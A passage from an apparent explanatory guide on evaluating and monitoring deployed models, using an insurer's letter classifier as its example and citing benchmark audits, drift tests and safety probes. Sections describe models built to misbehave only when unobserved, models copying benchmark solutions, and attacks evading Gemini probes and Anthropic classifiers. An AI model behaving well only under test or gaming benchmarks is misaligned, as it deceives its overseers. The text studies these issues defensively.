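| A visit from a plumber or other repairer | −2 |

A letter with three or more points is urgent. The flooded-kitchen letter gets three points for the water and loses two for the plumber who failed to stop it, so the table wrongly labels it routine. But a clerk can find the reason for the error in seconds, and can list every old letter whose label would change if the insurer deleted the table's last row.

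Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate. In an interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), she recalled using machine learning to plan repairs to New York's power grid from messy records, some dating to the 1880s. A complex model recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the power engineers could read them and point out errors in the models and the data. The simple models then became more accurate than the complex ones had been.

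Rudin's general argument is that noisy data cannot support very complex models. Suppose a network is right about 94% of claims and a points table about 92%, but 20% of the recorded labels are wrong at random. A model that is right with probability a will match the recorded label with probability

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a).

This is 76.4% for the network and 75.2% for the table, so noise has shrunk the gap from 2 points to 1.2 and made it harder to detect. Noise also affects training, because a flexible model has more ways to fit the errors.

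A Rashomon set is a group of many models that fit the same data about equally well. Rudin argues that a large set often contains a simple model, and that the insurer could choose from the set based on other criteria, such as equal treatment of different regions. She and her collaborators have proved that, under what she calls very general conditions, simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy.

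How much this helps depends on the source of the noise. Nobody can know for certain whether a borrower will repay a loan, so a complex model may predict repayment no better than a simple one. If the noise is clerical error, as in the example, the network does get two more claims in every hundred right, even though the test barely shows it.

Another objection is that simple models are harder to apply to free text. Rudin's main examples are loan decisions, criminal risk and healthcare, where the data often come as a table with meaningful columns. A customer with no heating might write "we have slept in our coats since Tuesday", which contains none of the obvious keywords. A network could first extract facts such as "no heating" and pass them to the points table, but how it extracted them would be as opaque as before. This would still be an improvement, because staff can check an extracted fact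 against the letter more easily than they can check a judgement of urgency.

Rudin's August 2026 answer to defenders of complex models depends on the data being noisy, and data other than tables can be noisy too. The insurer could test whether the argument applies to its letters by having two experienced clerks label the same 500 separately. If they disagree on 100, a simple model may do about as well as any other. If they disagree on only five, the labels are consistent enough to support a complicated rule, and the argument gives little reason to expect a keyword score to match a network. Rudin does not limit readable models to tables, and her lab's plans include cancer detection and AI-generated music.

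### Choosing a model for the claim letters

On a narrow task, a small tuned model can be nearly as accurate as a much larger one. In the LoRA experiments by Hu and colleagues, a tuned RoBERTa model with 355 million parameters scored about 91% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while a tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters scored about 92%. Both models are old and were tuned for the task, so the result does not show how a small classifier would compare with a current general model given only a prompt. The larger model's advantage is likely to be greatest on unusual letters, where the insurer has few labelled examples and broad training helps most.

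Suppose the insurer tries three of the options on its 2,000 held-out letters, 100 of which are urgent, and all three raise about the same number of false alarms.

| | Keyword score | 300-million classifier | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent letters found, out of 100 | 78 | 93 | 95 |
| Urgent letters missed in a year, at that rate | 11,000 | 3,500 | 2,500 |
| Relative running cost | Almost none | 1 | 27 |
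| Can staff read the whole rule? | Yes | No | No |

With these results, the keyword score would misfile about 7,500 more urgent letters a year than the classifier. A clear explanation would do little for a family that has gone three weeks without heating. If the score had found 92 instead of 78, the insurer would have good reason to prefer it.

The choice between the two networks is closer. A difference of two letters could easily be luck, and the classifier takes much less computing to test and experiment on. It is the better starting point unless a larger test confirms that the 8-billion model finds more urgent letters. The insurer would still not have a readable account of how the classifier sorts letters.

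The insurer can also combine a network with a few readable rules. It could send every letter containing the phrase "no heating" to the urgent pile, whatever the network's score. Some of these letters would be false alarms, such as one that mentions a fault from last year. But the rule would apply to every letter with that phrase, including kinds that nobody had tested.

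## Evaluation on held-out data

The insurer can measure how often its tuned model is wrong without knowing how the model works. It runs the 2,000 held-out letters through the model and compares the results with the labels its staff gave. If those letters are a random sample of the post, the share of errors estimates the error rate on other letters from the same post. The same reasoning would apply to a table of points or a human clerk, because it depends only on how the insurer picked the letters.

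### What a score of 96% supports

Suppose the model labels 1,920 of the 2,000 letters correctly, which is 96%. A different sample would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score s on n independent questions as

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n),

which comes to 0.44 percentage points here. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 95.1% to 96.9%. If the insurer repeated the test on many fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the model's true accuracy.

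Only 5% of the insurer's letters are urgent, so a program that marked every letter routine would be 95% accurate. The insurer therefore needs to count urgent letters marked routine separately from routine letters marked urgent.

| | Letters tested | Errors | Error rate | Errors in a year, at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 100 | 5 missed | 5% | 2,500 |
| Routine | 1,900 | 75 false alarms | 3.9% | 37,500 |

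The miss rate comes from only 100 letters, so it is much less certain than the overall score. A method suited to small counts gives a 95% interval of 1.6% to 11.3%, or about 800 to 5,600 missed letters a year.

Even if the model found all 100 urgent letters in the test, its true miss rate could still be up to about 3%, or 1,500 of the 50,000 urgent letters a year. A model with a miss rate of p finds all 100 with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. This is an example of the rule of three, which says that after n cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. To show that the miss rate is below one in a million, the insurer would need about 3 million urgent letters without a miss, which is 60 years of its post.

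The insurer could meet a more modest goal, such as measuring a miss rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, with about 1,800 urgent letters. A random sample would need about 36,000 letters to include that many, but staff could instead pull urgent letters from the files and use them to estimate only the miss rate.

Comparing two models takes fewer letters when both are tested on the same ones than when each gets a separate sample. In the last section's example, the 8-billion-parameter model found 95 urgent letters and the small classifier found 93. Suppose the large model found three that the small one missed, and missed one that the small one found. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from these letter-by-letter differences, which gives 2.0 points, compared with 3.4 if the results are treated as separate samples. Either way, the large model's lead is no larger than one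 standard error.

Models that sample their answers at random add more noise. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing test results, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. The insurer's software avoids this by always choosing the label with the higher score.

### Wrong labels

A confidence interval covers only chance variation in which letters were sampled, not labeling errors, which can be common even in a test set that experts have checked.

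SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model writes a fix for each one, and automatic tests check whether it works. Three experts had reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests checked for details that the problem description never mentioned. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

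Those 82 or so faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that met every requirement in the descriptions might score only about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faults in the test may have accounted for much of the apparent room for improvement.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers counted 249. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit that estimated 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable. This lower range is compatible with OpenAI's estimate because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests are too lenient.

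The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed some of the broken ones, probably in part because some tests are lenient.

For the insurer, labeling errors that hide the model's mistakes are the greater danger. Suppose that 20 of the 1,900 "routine" letters are really urgent, and that the model has learned from the same staff to mark such letters routine. The test counts all 20 as correct, so the measured miss rate is 5%. The model has actually missed 25 of 120 urgent letters, or 21%.

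Rechecking the 80 letters on which the model and the staff disagree would find none of these mistakes. OpenAI's first audit had the same limitation, because it covered only problems that a model often failed. Experienced clerks should therefore also relabel a random sample of the letters on which model and staff agreed, without seeing either label. A sample of 300 from the 1,825 letters that both called routine would contain about three of the 20 on average, enough to suggest a problem.

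### Letters that belong together

The standard error formula assumes that the letters are independent. But a customer with a leaking roof may write four times about the same claim, and a model that gets the first letter wrong will probably get the others wrong too.

Miller corrects for this by adding a term for each pair of questions in the same group, so the standard error grows if the model tends to get them right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one. On MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into many languages, it was 1.88 times the uncorrected one. It was only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test, so grouping does not always matter much.

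If every group contains m letters, and the correlation between the model's errors on two letters in a group is ρ, the correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If the 2,000 letters come from 500 claims with four letters each, and ρ is 0.5, the variance is 2.5 times as large and the interval widens to 94.6–97.4%. That range includes 95%, the accuracy the insurer could get by marking every letter routine.

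Grouping also weakens the rule of three. If the 100 urgent letters came from 25 claims, and the model always either caught or missed all of a claim's letters, a perfect result would rule out only miss rates above about 11%.

The insurer can test one letter per claim or use the corrected formula. It should also keep all the letters about one claim on the same side of the split. Otherwise the model may do well on a held-out letter because it trained on a near-copy.

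### Choosing a model with the test letters

Held-out letters stop being a fair test once the insurer uses them to make choices. Suppose its engineers tune 20 versions of the model with different settings, and every version has a true miss rate of 5% on urgent letters. If the versions' errors are unrelated, there is a 53% chance that at least one version finds at least 99 of the 100 urgent letters in the held-out set. The engineers would pick that version and report a miss rate of 1% or less. In practice the versions would tend to miss the same letters, which would lower that chance, but the reported miss rate would still tend to be too low.

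Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large the effect can become. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each and labeled every example at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They split the examples evenly into a training set and a held-out set, kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set because the selection had favored attributes that happened to match the held-out labels slightly better than chance.

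Picking the best of many training runs may also improve results very little. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 runs that fine-tuned BERT-base, an older language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The top 15% of runs on one set of examples did only 0.09% better than average on another. Selection worked better for the larger BERT model, whose runs differed more in real quality.

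The usual remedy is to make all choices on a separate validation set and use the test set once, at the end. Dwork and colleagues also propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets analysts reuse a held-out set safely. When a classifier's scores on the training and held-out sets are close, the algorithm reports only that they agree. When they are far apart, it reports the held-out score with random noise added. The analyst therefore learns too little about individual held-out examples to fit them by accident. It would be simpler for the insurer to label another 2,000 letters, since that many arrive in less than a day.

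### Test letters in the pre-training data

A model can also score well because it has seen the answers. GSM8K is a widely used set of school maths problems, and models did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) take this as a sign that the originals had probably reached the training data.

OpenAI looked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified more directly by using GPT-5 to probe three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach as it went. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning drew on release notes for the software it was repairing.

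These examples show that contamination happened but not how many points it added to each score. On SWE-Bench Pro, some models instead found answers during the test itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

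Private claim letters are less likely than public programming problems to appear in pre-training text. Still, a customer may have posted the same complaint on a website, and the insurer cannot search text that the developer withholds. The insurer could give the base model the first half of each held-out letter and check whether it reproduces the second half word for word. A match would be strong evidence that the letter was in the training text. A model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it, so failing to find a match would be only weak evidence that the letter was not there.

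A better safeguard is to test on letters that customers wrote after the developer released the base model. If the tuned model scored 97% on older letters and 94% on these, the gap could be due to contamination or to the newer letters being harder, so the insurer should have clerks compare the two sets before drawing a conclusion. In either case, 94% is the better estimate of the model's accuracy on next month's letters.

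### Whether the labels measure urgency

Construct validity is how well a test measures what its users want to know. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence of their benchmark's construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers of the same article agreed only moderately well.

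For example, if a benchmark reuses questions from an exam taken without a calculator, a good score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers, because the examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy.

The insurer's test uses real letters, but its labels could still measure the wrong thing. The company wants to identify customers who would be harmed by a three-week wait, but staff may have marked some letters urgent because the customer had phoned twice. If so, a model with a perfect score would have learned to favour persistent customers, even if every label accurately records what staff decided.

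*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that measures of the same thing should agree with one another (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from measures of other things (discriminant validity). The insurer could check whether its urgent labels correlate with emergency repair visits and with damage that worsened during a delay. It could also check that they don't closely follow the customer's premium.

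### Equal scores, different rules

If the labels are right and mean what the insurer intends, and the sample is large, independent and previously unused, the score is an excellent estimate of average accuracy on further post of the same kind. Two models with the same score can still follow quite different rules.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

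McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that looks only for shared words will conclude that it does. The models' accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 0% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Looking for shared words usually works in the ordinary data, so the standard test could not show which models relied on it.

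The difference did show up in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work which found that models using the shortcut and those using grammar lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Roughly, this means that changing one kind of model into the other by small steps requires passing through models with higher loss.

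BERT is very small by current standards, and a modern model would probably handle these sentences better, but other models have the same problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores. They tuned ten copies of a model to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values for tuning. The copies performed similarly on photographs from familiar types of camera, but their performance varied more on a type absent from training. They also tuned 30 copies of a large image model, and the copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with severely altered contrast.

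The same could happen with the insurer's LoRA runs. One run might learn to rely on mentions of water damage and another on signs of customer anger, if both fit the old letters equally well. Two models that are each 96% accurate can disagree on as many as 8% of letters, or 80,000 a year.

Sometimes a shortcut is the best rule for the test data, and then every accurate model is likely to learn it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The insurer would have the same problem if clerks stamped urgent letters "priority" before scanning them. The held-out letters would have the stamp too, so the model would do very well on them and then fail on new letters, which reach it unstamped. Retraining with another random seed would not help, and the insurer would have to remove the stamps from its data.

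### When the post changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model is tested on and those it receives in use. The proportions of different kinds of input can change, for example. Suppose a hard winter raises the share of urgent letters from 5% to 20%, while the model's error rates on urgent and routine letters stay the same. Overall accuracy falls only from 96.0% to 95.8%, but the number of missed urgent letters per thousand letters received rises from 2.5 to 10.

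The insurer can work this out in advance for any mix because it measured the two error rates separately, but it can't do so for a kind of letter that wasn't in the test. If next winter's storms cause a new kind of roof damage, the model's error rate on letters about it could be 2% or 60%, and the insurer couldn't tell which from the 2,000 old letters.

A change in the inputs can invalidate a test score, just as retraining or replacing the model can. The insurer might start accepting claims through a phone app, which would bring shorter messages with more spelling mistakes. The old score would then no longer apply, even though the weights had not changed.

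### Failures too rare for the test

Like the planted trigger phrase described earlier, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 letters will probably not appear in a test of 2,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from test inputs that almost cause them.

Suppose the insurer later uses its model to draft replies and worries that a draft might promise a payment that the policy doesn't cover. Most letters will never produce such a draft, but some are more likely to than others. For each test letter, the insurer could estimate the probability p of a false promise by generating many drafts or using the model's token probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest values of p tend to grow with the number of inputs, with each tenfold increase in inputs shrinking −ln p by roughly the same factor.

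For example, suppose the riskiest letter in 100 has a p of 0.1% and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 1%. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or to two-thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two-thirds again for each further tenfold increase in the number of letters gives a forecast for larger numbers.

| Number of letters | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
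| p for the riskiest letter | 0.1% | 1% | 4.6% | 13% | 26% |
| Source | Measured | Measured | Forecast | Forecast | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten riskiest inputs in each test. When they used 900 inputs to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about chemical and biological misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to look, but the margin is wide enough that a forecast of 13% could mean a true risk of 1.3%. The method also depends heavily on which ten inputs happen to be riskiest, and it assumes that the inputs in use resemble those in the test.

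Other methods estimate the probability of much rarer events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies transformers with one, two and four layers. It estimates the probability that a model's top choice will be a particular token, in cases where that probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Searching for inputs that trigger the token often finds none, which gives an estimate of zero. The paper's method works on the activations and breaks the event into stages. If each of six stages has a probability of 10% given the one before, the whole event has a probability of one in a million, but every stage is common enough to measure.

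This method was less biased than the best earlier one on two of the three models and about as biased on the third. The earlier method tended to overestimate, but Parulekar and Liu point out that this may be preferable if missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm. The new method's estimates depend on a statistical model of typical activations, which may be wrong in the unusual cases that matter.

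*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tested another approach on ten open-weight models and found close agreement with direct sampling. It claims accuracy only within the range that direct sampling could check. Extrapolated estimates are generally hard to verify beyond that range. An estimate of a one-in-a-billion failure is most valuable when testing a billion cases is impractical, but for a large model there is then no independent figure to compare it with.

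### Models that recognise a test

A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use could behave well only during the test. The five models that Kane and colleagues examined were designed with this kind of fault and misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their replies. Adding more test questions of the same sort would measure a model's good behaviour more precisely but would not expose the fault.

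The insurer's sorting test is of little concern here, because the held-out letters are real and in the same format as the daily post. Safety tests are more of a concern because their prompts are often short, tidy and obviously invented, and a model could learn to respond to those signs. The insurer could make its safety prompts look more like real requests and mix them into ordinary traffic, with the same instructions and formatting around them, but it could not be certain that it had removed every clue.

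### Testing beyond the random sample

The insurer can look for these problems by choosing some of its test letters deliberately. A simple first step is to report errors separately for groups of letters, such as those in dialect or from a particular region. If letters in dialect make up 0.5% of the post, the 2,000 held-out letters contain about ten of them. A model could get all ten wrong and lose only half a percentage point of accuracy, but it would mishandle 5,000 letters a year.

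Small groups need extra letters for their results to be reliable. If the 100 urgent letters divide evenly among five regions, a model that finds all 20 from one region could still miss about 14% of urgent letters there. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 groups and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly worse even if the model performs equally well on all of them. The insurer should confirm a bad result on fresh letters from that group.

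Paired letters, like those suggested earlier for spelling, test a particular suspicion more precisely. Suppose staff rewrite 500 letters in dialect and a clerk confirms that both versions of each deserve the same label, but the model's label changes from urgent to routine for 20 letters and from routine to urgent for four. If dialect made no systematic difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 650 tests. HANS similarly uses sentences for which two rules that usually give the same answer give different ones.

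To estimate the effect of distribution shift, the insurer can hold out a time period or a region instead of a random sample. It could train on letters up to December and test on those from January to June, or train on all regions but one and test on the one left out. If accuracy were 96% on a random sample but 91% on the later letters, 91% would be the more realistic forecast for next year, though it could still be wrong because next year may differ from this year in new ways.

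Tuning the model several times with different random seeds can reveal underspecification, and with LoRA this takes fairly little compute. If the runs disagree on a letter, the training data did not settle how to label it. In the image experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, pairs of tuned models disagreed on 6% of ordinary test photographs and on 25% of photographs of objects in unusual settings. Clerks could label the disputed letters and add them to the training data. If the insurer also uses these letters to choose between runs, it will need new ones for the final test.

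These tests all cover sorting. If another department might use the model to write text, the insurer also has to test behaviour that sorting doesn't involve, because tuning can change it by accident, as in emergent misalignment. The insurer could give both the base and tuned models the 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues and compare how often each complies. If the tuned model refused all 330, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.9% on its rate of compliance. That bound would apply only to instructions of that kind, in the wording and language of the test.

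## Monitoring after deployment

The insurer's tests cover letters that arrived before the model went into use. Once the model is sorting new letters, the company needs to know whether the error rates from those tests still hold, and it wants to catch individual mistakes before they harm anyone. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring broadly as any measurement of an AI system after it goes into at least partial use. The insurer could monitor four things.

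| What the insurer watches | A failure this can reveal | A failure this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming letters | Post that no longer resembles the test letters | A change in what counts as urgent |
| Labels, compared with what staff later find | A rise in the error rate | A mistake that nobody looks into |
| Activations | Something a probe has learned to recognise | Anything outside the probe's training |
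| Written reasoning | A bad reason that the model writes down | A reason that it leaves out |

Staff find routine letters misfiled as urgent much sooner than urgent letters misfiled as routine. At the error rates in the held-out test, the urgent pile would receive about 85,000 letters a year, including 37,500 routine ones that staff would notice as soon as they opened them. The 2,500 missed urgent letters would be mixed in with 912,500 routine ones and might go unopened for three weeks.

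### Testing for drift

Drift is distribution shift that develops over time. Practitioners commonly detect it with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of values differ by more than chance would explain. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several versions of this test on images.

Letters are too complicated to compare directly, so the insurer first has to reduce each one to a few numbers. Rabanser and colleagues got the best overall results by using the classifier's own output probabilities. The insurer would record the model's probability of "urgent" for the 2,000 held-out letters and for 2,000 letters from this week.

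For every possible probability s, it then calculates the share of each sample at or below s. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over s of |F_old(s) − F_new(s)|.

Suppose these are some of the results, including the largest gap:

| Probability of "urgent" at or below | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out letters | 80% | 88% | 91.5% | 96% |
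| This week's letters | 74% | 84% | 89% | 95% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

Finally, the insurer compares D with the gap that chance could produce. For samples of n and m letters, a gap larger than about 1.36√((n + m)/(nm)) would occur less than 5% of the time if nothing had changed. Here that threshold is 4.3 points, so a gap of 6 points indicates drift.

With 200 new letters, the limit would be 10 points, and the insurer would miss the same change. With a million letters in each sample, a gap of 0.2 points would trigger the alarm, though such a small change would hardly matter. A weekly test would give two or three false alarms a year. If the insurer tests several numbers for each letter, such as its length and probability, it can limit false alarms by dividing the 5% by the number of tests.

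The best method that Rabanser and colleagues tested detected, on average, 51% of the changes they simulated when given 200 new images and 79% when given 10,000. When a change affected only a tenth of the images, these rates fell to 28% and 66%. Removing some images of one class was especially hard to detect; the rates were 7% and 70%. A modest change in the proportion of urgent letters might be just as hard to notice, though results on images are only a rough guide to text.

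### Drift without errors, and errors without drift

Drift does not always make a model less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one half of the possible angles, then gave it photographs from the other half. The test easily detected the difference, but the classifier was still as accurate as before. They even found harmless drift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. For the insurer, a new footer in its phone app could alter every message without affecting any labels.

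Accuracy can also fall without any drift in the letters. Suppose the insurer decides in January to treat letters from households with a baby and no hot water as urgent, which adds 5,000 urgent letters a year. The model still marks them routine, as staff used to, so it now misses 7,500 of 55,000 urgent letters, or 13.6% instead of 5%. The letters and the model's probabilities have not changed, so no test that uses only these could detect the problem.

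To find out whether drift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. Staff then label the inputs that this classifier most confidently identifies as new and check how well the original model does on them. In the experiments, this required labeling only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. The insurer receives about 19,000 letters a week, so it might need to label 19 to 190 of them. The result would describe the most unusual letters, which could be much harder for the model than the rest.

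### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a way to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence alone. For the insurer, confidence would be the probability the model assigns to the label it chooses. The model got 80 of the 2,000 held-out letters wrong, so the insurer looks for a confidence threshold with exactly 80 of the 2,000 below it. If that threshold is 0.62 and 7% of next month's letters fall below it, the method estimates that the model is 93% accurate on that month's letters. The letters below the threshold need not be the ones the model got wrong, because the method matches only the totals.

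In tests on images and text, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. But Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work for every kind of shift. To determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new letters, a method needs some assumption about what changed. That assumption, combined with the labelled old letters and the unlabelled new ones, must also be enough to determine how likely each new letter is to be urgent.

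To see why, suppose a very simple model marks a letter urgent if it mentions heating and routine if it doesn't. Of every 1,000 old letters, 100 mention heating, and 40 of those are urgent. Another 10 urgent letters don't mention it. This winter, the number of letters that mention heating doubles. Here are two possible explanations:

| Per 1,000 letters | Before | More customers with boiler cover | More emergencies |
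|---|---|---|---|
| Letters that mention heating | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Urgent letters missed | 10 | 9 | 37 |
| False alarms | 60 | 120 | 51 |

If the insurer has sold more boiler cover, the share of heating letters that are urgent might still be 40%. Researchers call this covariate shift. If there are more emergencies, the share of urgent letters that mention heating might be the same as before, and so might the share of routine letters that do. This is label shift, and it implies that 74% of heating letters are now urgent. The insurer would see the same incoming letters in both cases, but the model would miss four times as many urgent ones under label shift.

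Staff could tell the two cases apart by reading 50 of the heating letters. They would expect about 20 to be urgent in the first case and 37 in the second. Labeling a few letters can therefore save the insurer from relying on an assumption it has no other way to check.

### Checking 200 letters a week

Clerks can monitor accuracy most directly by relabeling a random sample of letters without seeing the model's labels. If they checked 200 letters a week, they would find an average of eight errors a week at 96% accuracy and 14 at 93%. The standard error of the weekly score is 1.4 percentage points at 96% and 1.8 at 93%, so a fall from 96% to 93% is only about two standard errors.

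An insurer that raised the alarm at 14 errors would have one or two false alarms a year at 96% accuracy. If accuracy fell to 93%, the insurer would have a slightly better than even chance of noticing in any one week. Four weeks of combined results would show the fall clearly, because the expected number of errors rises from 32 to 56. By then the model would have misfiled about 2,300 more letters than at its old accuracy.

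A rise in missed urgent letters is even harder to notice. A weekly sample of 200 contains about ten urgent letters, so the clerks would find one miss every two weeks at a 5% miss rate, and one a week at 10%. After a year they would have checked about 520 urgent letters, enough to measure a 5% miss rate to within about two points either way.

The insurer could find more misses by checking only the routine pile, since staff read the urgent one anyway, and by concentrating on letters that the model nearly marked urgent. Suppose the closest 5% of the routine pile contains 60% of the misses. A letter checked there would be 12 times as likely to be a miss as one chosen at random from the whole pile. If clerks check 100 letters from this group and 100 from the rest each week, each checked letter represents about nine letters in the first group and about 167 in the second. Weighting the results by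 these numbers gives an unbiased estimate for the whole pile. Checking only the close cases would bias the estimate, because it would leave out the misses where the model was confident.

### How many alarms are right

The insurer might also want an automatic monitor that flags individual letters for a clerk to check. If a share π of the letters contains the error in question, and the monitor catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then the share of alarms that are right is

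rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose the monitor looks for one serious kind of mistake, which affects 1,000 of the million letters. It catches 90% of them and flags 1% of the rest. That produces 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only 8% of the 10,890 alarms are right. Reducing false flags makes a large difference:

| Share of other letters flagged | Alarms a year | Share of alarms that are right |
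|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,890 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1,899 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 90% |

The table assumes that the monitor still catches 90% of the mistakes, but a stricter threshold would usually catch fewer.

Even a monitor with only 8% of its alarms correct could be worth having. A clerk would read about 12 flagged letters to find each mistake, compared with about 1,000 if the letters were chosen at random. At three minutes per letter, checking every alarm would take about 545 hours a year. A larger risk than the time spent is that clerks who see 11 false alarms for every real one start to skim. The monitor would be a poor choice if each alarm triggered an automatic action, such as refusing a customer's request.

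### Activation probes at Google and Anthropic

A probe adds little computation because it uses activations that the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compares them with language models that read and classify each request.

| Error | Simple linear probe | DeepMind's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
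|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe averages its scores over every token, so it missed almost every attack in the long prompts. If a prompt has 100 attack tokens that each score 5 and 900,000 harmless tokens that each score −1, the attack raises the average only from −1 to about −0.999. The selected probe takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It works on long prompts even though all its training examples were short.

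Using the highest score can also cause false alarms, since a long harmless prompt contains many tokens that a probe could mistakenly score as harmful. One of the other designs, which picks out the highest-scoring single tokens, flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts is another solution, but it was 22 times as expensive.

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Kramár and colleagues got their best results by using the probe alone for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error rate than the probe or the language model alone, although these figures are highly uncertain.

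Google has used these findings to put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. The error rates above come from tests, and Kramár and colleagues report none from live use. If 100 requests in every million were attacks, the selected probe's error rates on short requests would produce about 91 correct alarms and 7,000 false ones, so a second check is essential before anyone acts on an alarm.

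*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that Anthropic tested in shadow deployment, where it processed real traffic but its decisions did not affect users. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system, and needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a single language-model classifier that reads every exchange.

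That flag rate means false alarms make up at most 0.05% of the traffic. But it doesn't measure misses, because a monitor that never flagged anything would have a lower rate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also had people try to get past the system.

### The Barclays method for agents

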